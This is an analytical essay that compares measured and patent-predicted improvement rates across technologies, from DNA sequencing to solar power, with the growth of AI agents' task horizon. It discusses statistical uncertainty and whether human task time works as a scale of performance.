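Cost per unit is a poor measure of improvement for a technology whose products keep changing, so the MIT researchers choose a figure of merit for each technology domain. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) require this figure to measure the domain's general function and to include the factors that influence buyers. Watts per dollar does this for solar power.

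Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, explain how to construct a metric for technological progress. They divide the output people want by something engineers must give up to get it, usually volume, mass, time or money. For energy storage, this gives watt-hours per litre, per kilogram and per dollar. The division keeps size alone from counting as progress. Two identical batteries hold twice the energy of one but also weigh twice as much, so their watt-hours per kilogram are the same.

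The researchers then search articles, trade magazines and industry reports for values of the figure of merit over as many years as possible, and fit a line to the logarithms of those values to get k. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) did this for 28 domains. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) published the data with two more domains, permanent magnets and hybrid corn. The collection has 398 observations, about 13 per domain. The table shows 11 of the 30 domains.

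| Domain | Figure of merit | Observations and period | k (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | Data rate × distance per dollar | 13, 1988–2002 | 0.651 | 1.1 |
| Wireless data transmission | Data rate | 15, 1970–2009 | 0.504 | 1.4 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | Resolution per second per dollar | 6, 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 1.5 |
| Memory chips | Transistors per chip | 20, 1959–2007 | 0.432 | 1.6 |
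| Industrial 3D printing | Speed × build volume / (layer thickness × machine size × cost) | 5, 1991–2006 | 0.376 | 1.8 |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 7, 1970–2004 | 0.293 | 2.4 |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × speed | 12, 1926–1975 | 0.122 | 5.7 |
| Solar power | Watts per dollar | 35, 1968–2009 | 0.095 | 7.3 |
| Batteries | Watt-hours per kilogram | 13, 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 9.9 |
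| Electric motors | Watts per kilogram | 11, 1881–1993 | 0.031 | 22 |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 20, 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 58 |

The median of all 30 rates is 0.15, about twice the median in Farmer and Lafond's collection. Again, the choice of technologies explains much of the difference, because eight of the 30 domains are technologies for storing, transmitting or processing data, and chemicals are almost absent.

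Koh and Magee estimate that information technology improved by 19% to 37% a year from the late nineteenth century to about 2004, while energy technology improved by 3% to 13%. They argue that energy technology improves more slowly because every conversion of energy wastes some of it, and because the parts of a machine that carries power have to suit one another, so engineers can seldom improve one part alone. Information systems divide more easily into modules that separate teams can improve at the same time. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) turned this idea into a mathematical model, in which domains improve at different rates because their components interact to different degrees and because performance responds differently to design changes, such as making a part smaller. The model agrees with several known facts, but its further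 predictions still need independent tests.

Some of the differences between domains come from the figures of merit themselves. When a figure of merit multiplies or divides several quantities, their rates add up. If Q = ab/c, then ln Q = ln a + ln b − ln c, so

k of Q = k of a + k of b − k of c.

The measure for 3D printing combines five quantities. If each improved at a rate of 0.075 a year, the combined rate would be 0.375, almost exactly the published figure. Powers have a similar effect. Halving the width of a transistor lets four times as many fit in the same area, so the rate for transistors per unit of area is twice the rate for width. These rates are correct for the quantities they describe, but a measure may have a high k because it combines many improvements, not because any one of them was fast.

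Some of the measures are also not divided by anything that would correct for size. For example, passengers multiplied by speed goes up when a manufacturer builds a bigger aircraft, even if the cost per passenger stays the same.

### Why researchers fit only record-breaking products

Triulzi and Magee measure how fast the best available products improve, so they fit each line only to observations that exceed every earlier one. For long series, they also leave out data from before 1976 where they can, to match the period their patent data cover. Koh and Magee similarly keep only the highest value in each period.

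This rule exists because most products on sale are far below the limit of what engineers can make. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, examined 1.74 million electronic components from the catalogues of two distributors. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they defined the frontier as the highest level that the top 1% of a year's products had reached so far. In the median case, only 1.46% of products came within 25% of it. Older and weaker components stay on sale, possibly because many buyers don't need the extra performance or would have to redesign their own products to benefit from it. An average over all the products would mostly reflect what customers choose to buy.

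M'Hamdi and Jeong also found that the frontier moves in jumps. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between observations as a substantial advance, and 78% of episodes of such advances lasted a single year. In three-year windows that opened with an advance, an average of 79% of the total gain came in the first year. Rates calculated from short records are therefore sensitive to their start and end dates. If the best product quadruples in performance in one year and then stays the same for four, k is 0.28 over the five years and zero over the last four.

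Fitting only records also has drawbacks. It removes every setback, which helps explain why the straight lines fit so well, accounting for at least 73% of the variation in each of the 30 domains. It can also hide stagnation, because a period without a new record adds no points. If progress stops after the last record, the fitted slope does not change. The aircraft series ends in 1975, so its k of 0.122 does not reflect progress in the half-century since.

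The Santa Fe data have no such filter and track industry-wide costs, which can rise as well as fall. The task horizon is more like the MIT series in this respect, because its trend tracks the best agents of each period rather than the ones most people use.

### How one technology can have several rates

DNA sequencing improves at 0.84 a year in Farmer and Lafond's data (doubling every ten months) and at 0.293 a year in Triulzi and Magee's (doubling every 28 months). The two datasets measure nearly the same quantity. Farmer and Lafond use the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome, which is a constant divided by the number of base pairs per dollar, because the genome's length is fixed.

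The two estimates for sequencing differ mainly in the period they cover. Farmer and Lafond's series has one value a year from 2001 to 2013, whereas Triulzi and Magee's has seven observations between 1970 and 2004. At Farmer and Lafond's rate of 0.84 a year, sequencing becomes about 24,000 times cheaper in 12 years. At Triulzi and Magee's rate of 0.293 a year, it becomes about 21,000 times cheaper in 34 years. The later series therefore shows slightly more improvement in about a third of the time. Joining the two series at 2001 gives a rate of roughly 0.45 a year for 1970 to 2013.

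Progress was very uneven even within the later period. The volatility was 0.83, so cost falls 81% in a year one standard deviation better than average and hardly at all in a year one standard deviation worse. The figure of 0.84 measures an exceptional 12 years and is therefore a poor guide to how fast sequencing improves over a generation.

Batteries show a similar effect, even with the same metric, watt-hours per kilogram. Koh and Magee report that it rose about 2.8% a year between 1884 and 2005, while Triulzi and Magee report a rate of 0.07 between 1970 and 2004. The longer record also gives the lower rate for wireless transmission. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) reports 26% a year for 1946 to 2009, about half of Triulzi and Magee's 0.504 for 1970 to 2009.

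The choice of figure of merit can matter as much as the period. Koh and Magee found that, from 1889 to 2005, the power an electricity transmission line carries multiplied by the distance it covers grew 13.2% a year, but the same quantity per dollar of construction cost grew only 4.3% a year. Engineers made lines longer and more powerful largely by spending more on them. Koh and Magee acknowledge that the cost estimates are unreliable but believe the gap is real. Such large gaps seem unusual. The MIT group calculated rates for 71 figures of merit across its first 28 domains, and *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* describes the rates as similar whichever constraint, such as cost, is in the denominator.

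Rates also depend on how broadly one defines the technology. Optical data transmission, the fastest of the 30 domains, improved at 0.651 a year between 1988 and 2002. Koh and Magee studied the wider function of sending information by cable, using a similar measure of data rate, distance and cost, and found that it improved 19% a year from 1850 to 2004. The rate for optical transmission was more than three times this long-run rate.

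The cost of building wind farms is falling more and more slowly because only the turbines are getting cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbine costs have fallen about 4% a year since 1980, in line with Farmer and Lafond's figure for Denmark. Other costs, such as installation and permits, have not fallen at all, so they make up a growing share of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. For solar power, the modules and the other building costs have both fallen about 12% a year, and the researchers forecast a continuing exponential decline.

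The data source alone can change a technology's estimated improvement rate. In *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017) estimated the growth of corn yields using data from seed companies' patents and from field tests in several American states. Their rates range from 0.012 to 0.024, a twofold difference for the same crop measured in the same unit.

The estimated rates for solar modules are reassuringly close, even though they come from different methods and from different, overlapping periods. Farmer and Lafond found a k of 0.10, Triulzi and Magee found 0.095, and Baumgärtner and Farmer found 12% a year. Solar power also has the longest series in the MIT collection, with 35 observations. Genome sequencing has seven, and 3D printing and fuel cells have five each. Rates based on so few points deserve much less confidence, however well the line fits them.

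### Technologies without a measured rate

These collections cover a small part of technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) count reliable measured rates for just over 30 domains, which together account for less than 15% of American patents. Measuring a rate directly requires many performance figures over a long period. Researchers have rarely, if ever, collected such figures in some large fields, including clinical medicine and software, the field closest to AI agents.

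Technologies without measured rates may well improve more slowly on average than the measured ones. Koh and Magee had more trouble finding historical data for energy than for information technology, and they suggest this is because people keep less careful records of progress when there is less of it. If that holds generally, the median rates of 0.07 and 0.15 are too high for technology as a whole. To check this, researchers need rates for the unmeasured domains, which they have so far had to infer from patents.

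## Improvement rates predicted from patents

Singh, Triulzi and Magee used patents to cover technologies whose improvement rates nobody has measured. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), they divided nearly all United States patents into 1,757 technology domains and predicted each domain's improvement rate from the pattern of citations between patents. The predicted rates average 19.2% a year and reach 228.8% for the fastest domain. However, the predictions are fairly rough, and the highest ones far exceed any rate in the data used to develop the method.

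### Sorting patents into domains

Patent offices file each invention under one or more classes. The US system groups inventions mainly by function, while the International Patent Classification groups them mainly by the knowledge they use. A technology domain combines one function with one body of knowledge, so the researchers looked for patents that share both a US class and an international class. More than half of the roughly 284,000 possible pairs of classes contain no patents.

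A pair counts as a domain if it contains at least 100 patents and more than chance would put there. *Systems and Methods to Estimate Rate of Improvement for All Technologies* (2024), a patent application for the method, works through some examples from the 5,083,263 patents in the data. The US class for internal-combustion engines has 62,113 patents and the matching international class has 35,318. If the two classes were unrelated, the number of patents in both would be about

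62,113 × 35,318 / 5,083,263 = 432.

This pair actually shares 20,575 patents, so it counts as a domain. Image projectors and electrical switchboards would share about nine patents by chance but share only two, so the method discards that pair.

Many patents belong to several pairs, and the method assigns each one to the largest. The 1,757 resulting domains contain 97.2% of the patents. The 114 largest domains hold 56% of all patents, while the 1,153 smallest hold less than 8%. The classes are broad, and according to the patent application, earlier work often found that specific technologies correspond to finer subdivisions. Pairs with fewer than 100 patents may include important emerging technologies, according to the same application.

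### From citations to a rate

Patents cite earlier patents, which links them into a network. The method measures a patent's centrality in this network by counting the chains of citations that pass through it. If three chains lead into a patent and four lead out, 12 chains pass through it.

These counts depend partly on a patent's age and on how freely people in its field cite one another. To correct for this, the researchers compare each count with the counts in 1,000 copies of the network with shuffled citations. They then rank the patent against others from the same year. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that averages 0.5 across all patents.

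In *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020) compared several patent measures as predictors of the 30 measured rates in the MIT collection. They repeatedly fitted a regression to a random half of the domains and used it to predict the rates of the other half. The most reliable predictor was the average centrality of the patents that a domain's patents cite, which accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. The number of patents in a domain is a much weaker predictor of its rate, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*.

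It isn't clear why patent centrality predicts improvement rates. Domains that build on central patents may gain more from advances in other technologies, or other technologies may make more use of a domain because it improves quickly.

For the 1,757 domains, Singh and colleagues used the centrality of each domain's own patents three years after they were granted. Their equation is

k = exp(6.22X − 4.97) × exp(σ²/2),

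where X is the average centrality of the domain's patents. The expression 6.22X − 4.97 is a least-squares line fitted to ln k for the 30 measured domains, and σ² is the variance of the errors around that line. The second factor is needed because the exponential of an average logarithm is lower than the average rate. In the patent application, the squared errors add up to 10.68. Dividing by 28 (30 domains minus two fitted coefficients) gives a σ² of 0.38, which makes the second factor about 1.21.

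Memory chips, for example, have an average centrality of 0.632 in Triulzi and Magee's data, so

k = exp(6.22 × 0.632 − 4.97) × 1.21 = 0.354 × 1.21 = 0.43.

The measured rate is 0.432. Few of the predictions are this accurate. The equation is also very sensitive to centrality, since an increase of 0.11 in X doubles the predicted rate.

### The distribution of predicted rates

Most of the predicted rates are low. More than 60% of the domains have rates below 12.5% a year, and 82.7% have rates below 25%. The slowest domain, at 1.9%, is mechanical skin treatment for removing hair and wrinkles. Only 201 domains, or 11%, exceed 36.5%, the rate that Singh and colleagues use for integrated circuits. A small number of very fast domains raise the mean to 19.2%, well above the typical domain's rate.

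The predicted improvement rate for robotics is 18.5%, slightly below average, according to a Wall Street Journal article by Christopher Mims cited in Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021).

Only 12 of the 30 measured domains (40%) have rates below 12.5%. The predictions therefore support Koh and Magee's suspicion that technologies without good performance records tend to improve more slowly. However, these percentages count every domain equally, whether it has 100 patents or 20,000.

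The fastest 20 domains are all related to software. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, puts their rates at 142% or more and mentions network defence and business process automation among them. The highest rate, 228.8%, belongs to network management for client-server applications, in which one computer provides services to others. (ITIF misprints this rate as 288.8%.)

### Two readings of 228.8%

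If a rate of 228.8% a year is an exponential constant, k is 2.288 and the doubling time is 3.6 months. If it is a yearly increase, k is ln 3.288 = 1.19 and the doubling time is 7.0 months.

The table shows how much the choice matters at different rates.

| Stated rate per year | Doubling time if the rate is k | Doubling time if it is a yearly increase |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5.5 years | 5.9 years |
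| 19.2% (mean) | 3.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 36.5% | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 142% | 5.9 months | 9.4 months |
| 228.8% (fastest) | 3.6 months | 7.0 months |

The predicted rates appear to be yearly increases, since Singh and colleagues describe them as percentage changes per year and ITIF writes of the fastest domains "growing at least 142 percent per year".

But the calculation produces an exponential constant, k. The regression was trained on Triulzi and Magee's measured rates, which are values of k, so it predicts values of k, and the equation has no later step that converts them to yearly increases. For memory chips, it gives 43%, which matches the measured k, while the yearly increase would be 54%. The tables in the patent application also label the percentages "predicted K". This is much stronger evidence than the wording, so 228.8% should be read as a k of 2.288.

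The benchmark for integrated circuits is less helpful because MIT News gives two figures for it. One, in a chart caption, is 36.5%, close to the measured k of 0.363 for processors. The other, in a quotation from Magee, is 42%, close to the 41% yearly increase of a quantity that doubles every two years.

Mistaking k for a yearly increase gives the fastest domain a doubling time of 7.0 months, which happens to equal the long-run figure for AI agents' task horizon. The domain would then seem to improve at the same pace as the agents, when its predicted rate is almost twice as high.

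### How accurate the predictions are

Triulzi and Magee list predicted and measured rates for the 30 domains. The predictions come from the earlier version of the model, which uses the centrality of cited patents. The table shows seven of the domains.

| Domain | Measured k | Predicted k | Predicted ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 0.012 | 0.048 | 4.0 |
| Permanent magnets | 0.048 | 0.179 | 3.7 |
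| Solar power | 0.095 | 0.161 | 1.7 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 | 0.4 |
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 | 3.1 |
| Memory chips | 0.432 | 0.454 | 1.1 |
| Optical data transmission | 0.651 | 0.375 | 0.6 |

In 21 of the 30 domains, the prediction is within a factor of two of the measured rate. Optical data transmission has the highest measured rate, but the model ranks it seventh. Since the regression was fitted to these domains, its errors on other domains are probably larger.

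The newer model, which produced the 1,757 rates, is about as accurate as the earlier one. Its predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. For a new domain of average centrality, the 95% prediction interval for k runs from about 0.04 to about 0.54, or from performance doubling every 17 years to doubling every 15 months. These errors partly cancel out in an average over many domains, so the overall distribution is more reliable than the predicted rate for any one domain.

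### Whether the highest rates are credible

The highest measured rate in the training data is 65.1% a year, so any higher prediction is an extrapolation. The equation gives 228.8% for a domain with an average centrality of about 0.90. The highest centralities among the 30 measured domains are 0.763 for electronic computation and 0.643 for optical data transmission. Cross-validation on random halves of these domains could not test predictions so far outside their range.

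Electronic computation is thus the only measured domain near the fast end of the list, and the earlier model overestimates its rate threefold. At the measured k of 0.33, computations per second double about every 25 months and improve 27-fold in ten years. At the predicted k of 1.02, they would double every eight months and improve 27,000-fold in ten years. The newer equation predicts a k of 0.97, which is only slightly closer to the measured value.

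A different measure of computing performance might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it. Even if computing speed doubles every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's law, k is only 0.46. If the model overestimated the fastest software domain by the same factor as electronic computation, that domain's k would be about 0.74 instead of 2.29. One domain is too little evidence for such a correction, but it is a reason to suspect that the highest predicted rates are too high.

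The predicted rates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Singh and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of k, so predicted rates rise exponentially with centrality. Fitting a straight line to k itself, using the same 30 domains, gives a rate of only about 0.61 at a centrality of 0.90. At the slow end, this fit wrongly predicts that hybrid corn yields are falling. The logarithmic fit avoids negative rates, but that isn't evidence that it works at high centralities. The two fits differ so much for the fastest domains because there are no measured rates there to constrain them.

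Such measurements would be hard to get, because the fastest domains are in software, which has few if any long performance records. So the true rates could be higher or lower than predicted. The patent data also end in mid-2015, almost four years before GPT-2, so none of the rates describes the technology behind current AI agents.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee published a revised version of the study as *Technological improvement rate predictions for all technologies* (2021), in which they call the rates "predicted" instead of "estimated". It covers the same 1,757 domains, but the rates now range from 2% to 216%, according to MIT News. The highest rate is for "Dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels". If 216% is read as a k of 2.16, the doubling time for that domain is 3.9 months, only slightly different from the shortest doubling time in the earlier version.

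Changes to the method affect individual domains much more than the mean. The patent application compares rates based on the centrality of a domain's own patents with rates based on the patents they cite. The mean is 19% with the first measure and 18% with the second, but the maximum rises from 230% to 262%, and one domain's rate differs by 122 percentage points. The 30 measured domains give almost no reason to prefer either measure, since the first explains 62% of the variance and the second 63%.

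Supply Side Liberal recommends some skepticism about the predictions and suggests checking them by measuring progress in a random sample of domains. Only about one domain in nine has a predicted rate above 36.5%, so a random sample would mostly test slower domains. Testing the highest predicted rates would require deliberately choosing some of the fast software domains and finding a performance measure for each.

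## Where the AI rate falls

The task horizon of AI agents has grown faster than any technology in the two measured collections has improved, whichever estimate of the horizon's doubling time is used. At the long-run rate, however, its lead over DNA sequencing is small compared with the uncertainty. Among the 1,757 rates predicted from patents, the horizon ranks anywhere from first to below twentieth, depending on the estimate. This ranking compares only the rates, without considering whether minutes of human work belong on the same scale as watts per dollar.

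### The ranking

Estimates of the AI doubling time range from the long-run seven months (k = 1.19) to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 (k = 2.31). Between them is METR's estimate of 131 days for models released since 2023 (k = 1.94). That k value uses METR's unrounded 130.8 days, since 131 days gives 1.93 and a slightly different rank.

The table ranks these values, along with METR's more exact long-run figure of 196 days. The multiples compare each value with the rate of the fastest technology in each collection, which is DNA sequencing (0.84) for Farmer and Lafond and optical data transmission (0.651) for Triulzi and Magee. The patent ranks are based on the list in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* and assume that its percentages are values of k.

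| Doubling time of task horizon | k (95% interval) | Rank against 53 unit costs | Rank against 30 measured domains | Rank against 1,757 patent domains | Patent rank across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019–2025) | 1.19 (1.05–1.53) | 1st (1.4 times DNA sequencing) | 1st (1.8 times optical transmission) | 24th or lower | 19th to 27th or lower |
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 1.29 (1.14–1.56) | 1st (1.5 times) | 1st (2.0 times) | 21st or lower | 18th to 25th or lower |
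| 131 days (since 2023) | 1.94 (1.57–2.37) | 1st (2.3 times) | 1st (3.0 times) | 7th | 1st to 18th |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 2.31 | 1st (2.8 times) | 1st (3.5 times) | 1st | – |

Even the lowest AI value in the table, 1.05, exceeds every measured rate for other technologies. The median technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection takes about ten years to halve in cost. In that time, at the seven-month rate, the AI horizon would double 17 times and grow more than 100,000-fold.

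### How firm the lead over DNA sequencing is

The rate of 0.84 for DNA sequencing has a standard error of about 0.24 if each year's shock is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a model in which part of each shock carries over into the following year, and for DNA sequencing they estimate the carried-over share θ at 0.26. With n yearly changes, this multiplies the variance of the average rate by

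1 + 2θ(n − 1) / (n(1 + θ²)).

For n = 12, the factor is 1.45, and the standard error rises to 0.29.

The interval for the seven-month rate implies a standard error of about 0.12. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is then

√(0.29² + 0.12²) = 0.31.

The difference is 1.19 − 0.84 = 0.35, or 1.1 standard errors. If the two underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The AI rate since 2023, however, exceeds that of DNA sequencing by about three standard errors.

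The lead over optical data transmission looks firmer. The standard error of a fitted slope follows from the share of variation that the line explains, R², and the number of observations:

standard error = k√((1/R² − 1) / (n − 2)).

Triulzi and Magee report an R² of 0.93 for this domain. If the fit used all 13 observations, the standard error of the rate is 0.05, so the rate is still far below the AI estimates after allowing for that error.

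METR's intervals are probably too narrow for these comparisons, though. METR estimated how much the doubling time might change with other tasks and other runs, but kept the sequence of models fixed. Growth from model to model has been uneven. On the newer set of tasks, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to only about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released 14 months later. It then grew 12-fold in nine months, to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

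Farmer and Lafond's relation between volatility and improvement gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. For a k of 1.19, it predicts a volatility of

0.02 + 0.76 × 1.19 = 0.92.

Over six years, the standard error would be 0.92/√6 = 0.38, three times the standard error implied by the published interval. The 95% interval would run from about 0.45 to 1.93 and include the rates of hard disks, optical transmission and DNA sequencing. This calculation extrapolates the relation beyond the fastest technology used to fit it, so the numbers are only rough. If they are roughly right, six years of data cannot establish a lasting lead over the fastest measured technologies.

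Past growth is much less uncertain. DNA sequencing became about 24,000 times cheaper in 12 years. The horizon had to grow from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 13 hours to match that factor. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, less than eight years after GPT-2, although on a harder set of tasks. The horizon has thus grown by a larger factor in eight years than sequencing costs fell by in 12. The standard errors affect whether we can conclude that agents have a faster underlying trend, which a forecast would need to establish.

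### The software domains ahead of the horizon

Six patent domains have predicted rates above the horizon's 1.94, and all of them concern computer networks:

- management of client-server networks (2.288)
- information exchange across several channels (2.139)
- security of company networks (2.025)
- network messaging, including advertising (1.964)
- control of individual users' access to company networks (1.959)
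- management of network addresses and access (1.943)

Data encryption follows at 1.934. It would move ahead of the horizon if one rounded METR's doubling time to 131 days.

The rank of the seven-month rate (1.19) is less exact because Singh and colleagues list individual rates only for the 20 fastest, 20 slowest and 50 largest domains. All of the 20 fastest exceed it, as do three more of the largest: liquid-crystal displays (1.286), electronic commerce (1.228) and data safety in distributed computing (1.210). So at least 23 domains improve faster than the seven-month rate, and at most 201 do, since only 201 exceed the paper's benchmark of 0.365 for integrated circuits.

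A reasonable guess is that about 40 domains have rates above 1.19. The 50 largest domains include three of the 20 fastest and another three with rates between 1.19 and the twentieth-fastest rate, 1.421. If smaller domains follow the same pattern, about 20 domains fall in that range. This estimate is based on only three domains, so the true number could easily be half or twice as large.

The horizon's growth looks less exceptional when we count patents instead of domains. The 23 known domains are 1.3% of the total but contain 5.3% of the patents, mainly because network management and data management are among the largest domains. The horizon's growth also stands out less within its own field. Singh and colleagues place 174 domains in computers and communications, and 106 of these (61%) have predicted rates above 0.365, compared with about 6% of domains in the other fields combined.

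These ranks depend on predictions that are typically off by a factor of 1.9. The 3.6-month rate is only 1% faster than the fastest domain's (a doubling time of 3.60 months against 3.64), which is too small a difference to show which is faster. Errors could also move the seven-month rate up the ranking. If the patent method overstates the rates of its fastest domains by a factor of 1.92 or more, the horizon ranks first even at the seven-month rate of 1.19. The method overstates the rate of electronic computation, the only measured domain near the fast end, by a factor of three.

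### Mistakes that change the rank

The easiest mistake is to compare a yearly increase with a continuous rate. With a seven-month doubling time, the AI rate ranks 24th or lower, but this mistake makes it appear to tie with the fastest patent domain. The mistake also inflates the multiples. With a 3.6-month doubling time, the AI continuous rate is 2.8 times the 84% continuous rate of DNA sequencing, but the AI yearly increase of 908% is almost 11 times that 84%.

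Another mistake is to compare the fastest recent stretch of AI progress with another technology's average over decades. The 89-day doubling time for models released since 2024 implies improvement at 3.4 times the rate of DNA sequencing, while the seven-month doubling time implies 1.4 times. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. A trend that starts at such a point describes a fast period, and other technologies have had fast periods too.

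If DNA sequencing is modelled as a random walk with its trend, volatility and carried-over shocks, its improvement rate would average at least 1.19, the long-run AI rate, in about one six-year period out of five. It would average at least 1.94, the AI rate since 2023, in only about one three-year period out of 40. The long-run AI rate is therefore within the normal range for a few good years of sequencing. The rate since 2023 would be unusual even for a short period, although less surprising if that period were the best stretch in a long record.

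The rank also changes if the rate comes from a single product line. Singh and colleagues' rates describe the record-breaking products of a whole domain, whichever company makes them. Performance within one company or product generation often levels off while a rival or successor continues the domain's trend, so a single line can be misleading. In METR's data, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, a k of about 0.04, the same as the rate for Danish wind turbines. It rose from 101 to 320 minutes between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released six months apart in 2025, a k of about 2.3.

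METR's trend avoids this problem by following the best models from any developer. But it measures performance on a fairly narrow range of software tasks, whereas a patent domain can be very broad. The network management domain has 64,666 patents, and some activities within it have surely improved faster than the domain as a whole. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify, because models are easier to train on tasks with checkable answers. The rate for everything AI agents do might therefore be lower than the rate for METR's tasks.

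### Comparisons with Moore's law

Moore's law is the usual reference point for the growth of the task horizon, but it has several versions. The table shows each AI rate divided by the rates from three of them.

| Doubling time of task horizon | Transistors per chip (k = 0.35) | Computing speed (k = 0.46) | Transistors per dollar (k = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 131 days | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
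| 3.6 months | 6.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

A claim that AI agents improve "several times faster than Moore's law" is therefore correct for any of these combinations, but the multiple ranges from 2.4 to 6.7. It depends more on the AI period chosen than on the version.

Published comparisons focus more on the shape of the curve and its influence than on such ratios. Nguyen and Fithian report that the New York Times compared METR's chart to Moore's law, and they credit the chart with convincing many people that AI as a whole is advancing exponentially. They also cite Jacob Steinhardt, who likened the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising atmospheric carbon dioxide. Steinhardt argued that the Keeling Curve helped orient global climate strategy and that METR's chart could do the same for AI risks.

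Nguyen and Fithian object that both analogies overlook a difference in what the charts plot. Carbon dioxide concentrations and transistor counts are physical quantities that people can measure directly, while a task horizon is a statistical estimate that can change with a better method or a different set of tasks. METR's January 2026 revision supports the objection. It mainly changed the tasks, but also the testing software and the set of models, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The ranking against measured technologies still holds, because even 165 days gives a k of 1.53, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

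Errors in the human completion times affect the rank even less. ErnestScribbler found that they change the doubling time by less than 10%. If the doubling time changed by 10% in either direction, the 131-day rate would still rank first in both measured collections, and its rank among the patent domains would range from 2nd to 14th.

Moore's law has a much longer record. Farmer and Lafond's series for transistors covers 38 years, during which a transistor became roughly 100 million times cheaper. If the task horizon grew by the same factor from GPT-2's 2 seconds, it would reach about 60,000 hours, or 30 years of full-time work. Doubling every seven months, it would reach that length in late 2034.

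## Whether human time can serve as a unit of performance

The ranking of improvement rates treats an agent with a two-hour horizon as performing twice as well as an agent with a one-hour horizon. But a task that takes people twice as long may not demand twice as much of an AI agent. If it demands less than twice as much, the growth of the horizon exaggerates how fast agents have improved. Measurement theory, the study of when numbers can represent properties of things, helps identify which comparisons depend on equating twice the horizon with twice the performance.

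### Types of scale

The theory owes much to a dispute over whether sensation can be measured. In 1932, the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether anyone could measure how strongly people feel a stimulus, and in 1940 its 19 members still disagreed. One member argued that a numerical law of sensation is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add two sensations. The committee's test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement. Each kind allows certain changes to its numbers without loss of information, and conclusions should not depend on those changes.

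| Scale | Example | Permitted changes | Typical statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Football players' numbers | Swapping any labels | A and B differ |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | A is harder than B |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius, calendar dates | Multiplying by a constant and adding a constant | The gap from A to B equals the gap from C to D |
| Ratio | Length, weight, periods of time | Multiplying by a constant | A is twice B |

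An improvement rate normally needs a ratio scale. It is calculated from logarithms, which Stevens considers proper only on such a scale, because moving the zero point changes every ratio. If a city's average temperature rises from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius in a year, the number doubles and k is 0.69. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 50 to 68 degrees, and k is 0.31.

Time is measured on a ratio scale, so a horizon in minutes can meaningfully be said to have doubled, but this does not mean that the agent's ability has doubled. The length of the mercury column in a thermometer is also on a ratio scale, yet a column twice as long does not mean that the room is twice as hot. The physicist Ernst Mach noted in 1896 that different thermometer liquids expand unevenly relative to one another, so equal steps on one thermometer are unequal steps on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia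 of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Mach thought there was no fact about which liquid expands more evenly until people chose a standard. METR similarly chose human time as its standard, and other choices were available.

### A change of power

Switching from minutes to hours leaves k alone, because it multiplies every horizon by the same factor. Raising every horizon to a power does not. If an agent's performance is really its horizon q raised to the power a, then

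ln(q^a) = a ln q,

so the fitted line is a times as steep, and

k′ = a × k and T′ = T / a.

If difficulty grows as the square root of human time (a = 0.5), a task that takes people four times as long is twice as difficult. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months then corresponds to performance that doubles every 7.2 months. The long-run doubling time rises from seven months to 14 (k = 0.59), and AI agents' rate of improvement falls below those of both DNA sequencing and optical data transmission.

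The table shows the power at which the AI rate would equal another technology's rate. Below that power, the other technology is improving faster.

| Technology | k | Power for the 7-month rate | Power for the 131-day rate | Power for the 3.6-month rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Optical data transmission | 0.651 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Transistors per chip (Moore's law) | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
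| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

If difficulty is proportional to human time raised to the power 0.71, a task that takes people ten times as long is about five times as difficult. With a power of 0.36, it is 2.3 times as difficult. Neither ratio is absurd, but the longer task would have to be only about 20% more difficult to bring the long-run AI rate down to that of solar modules.

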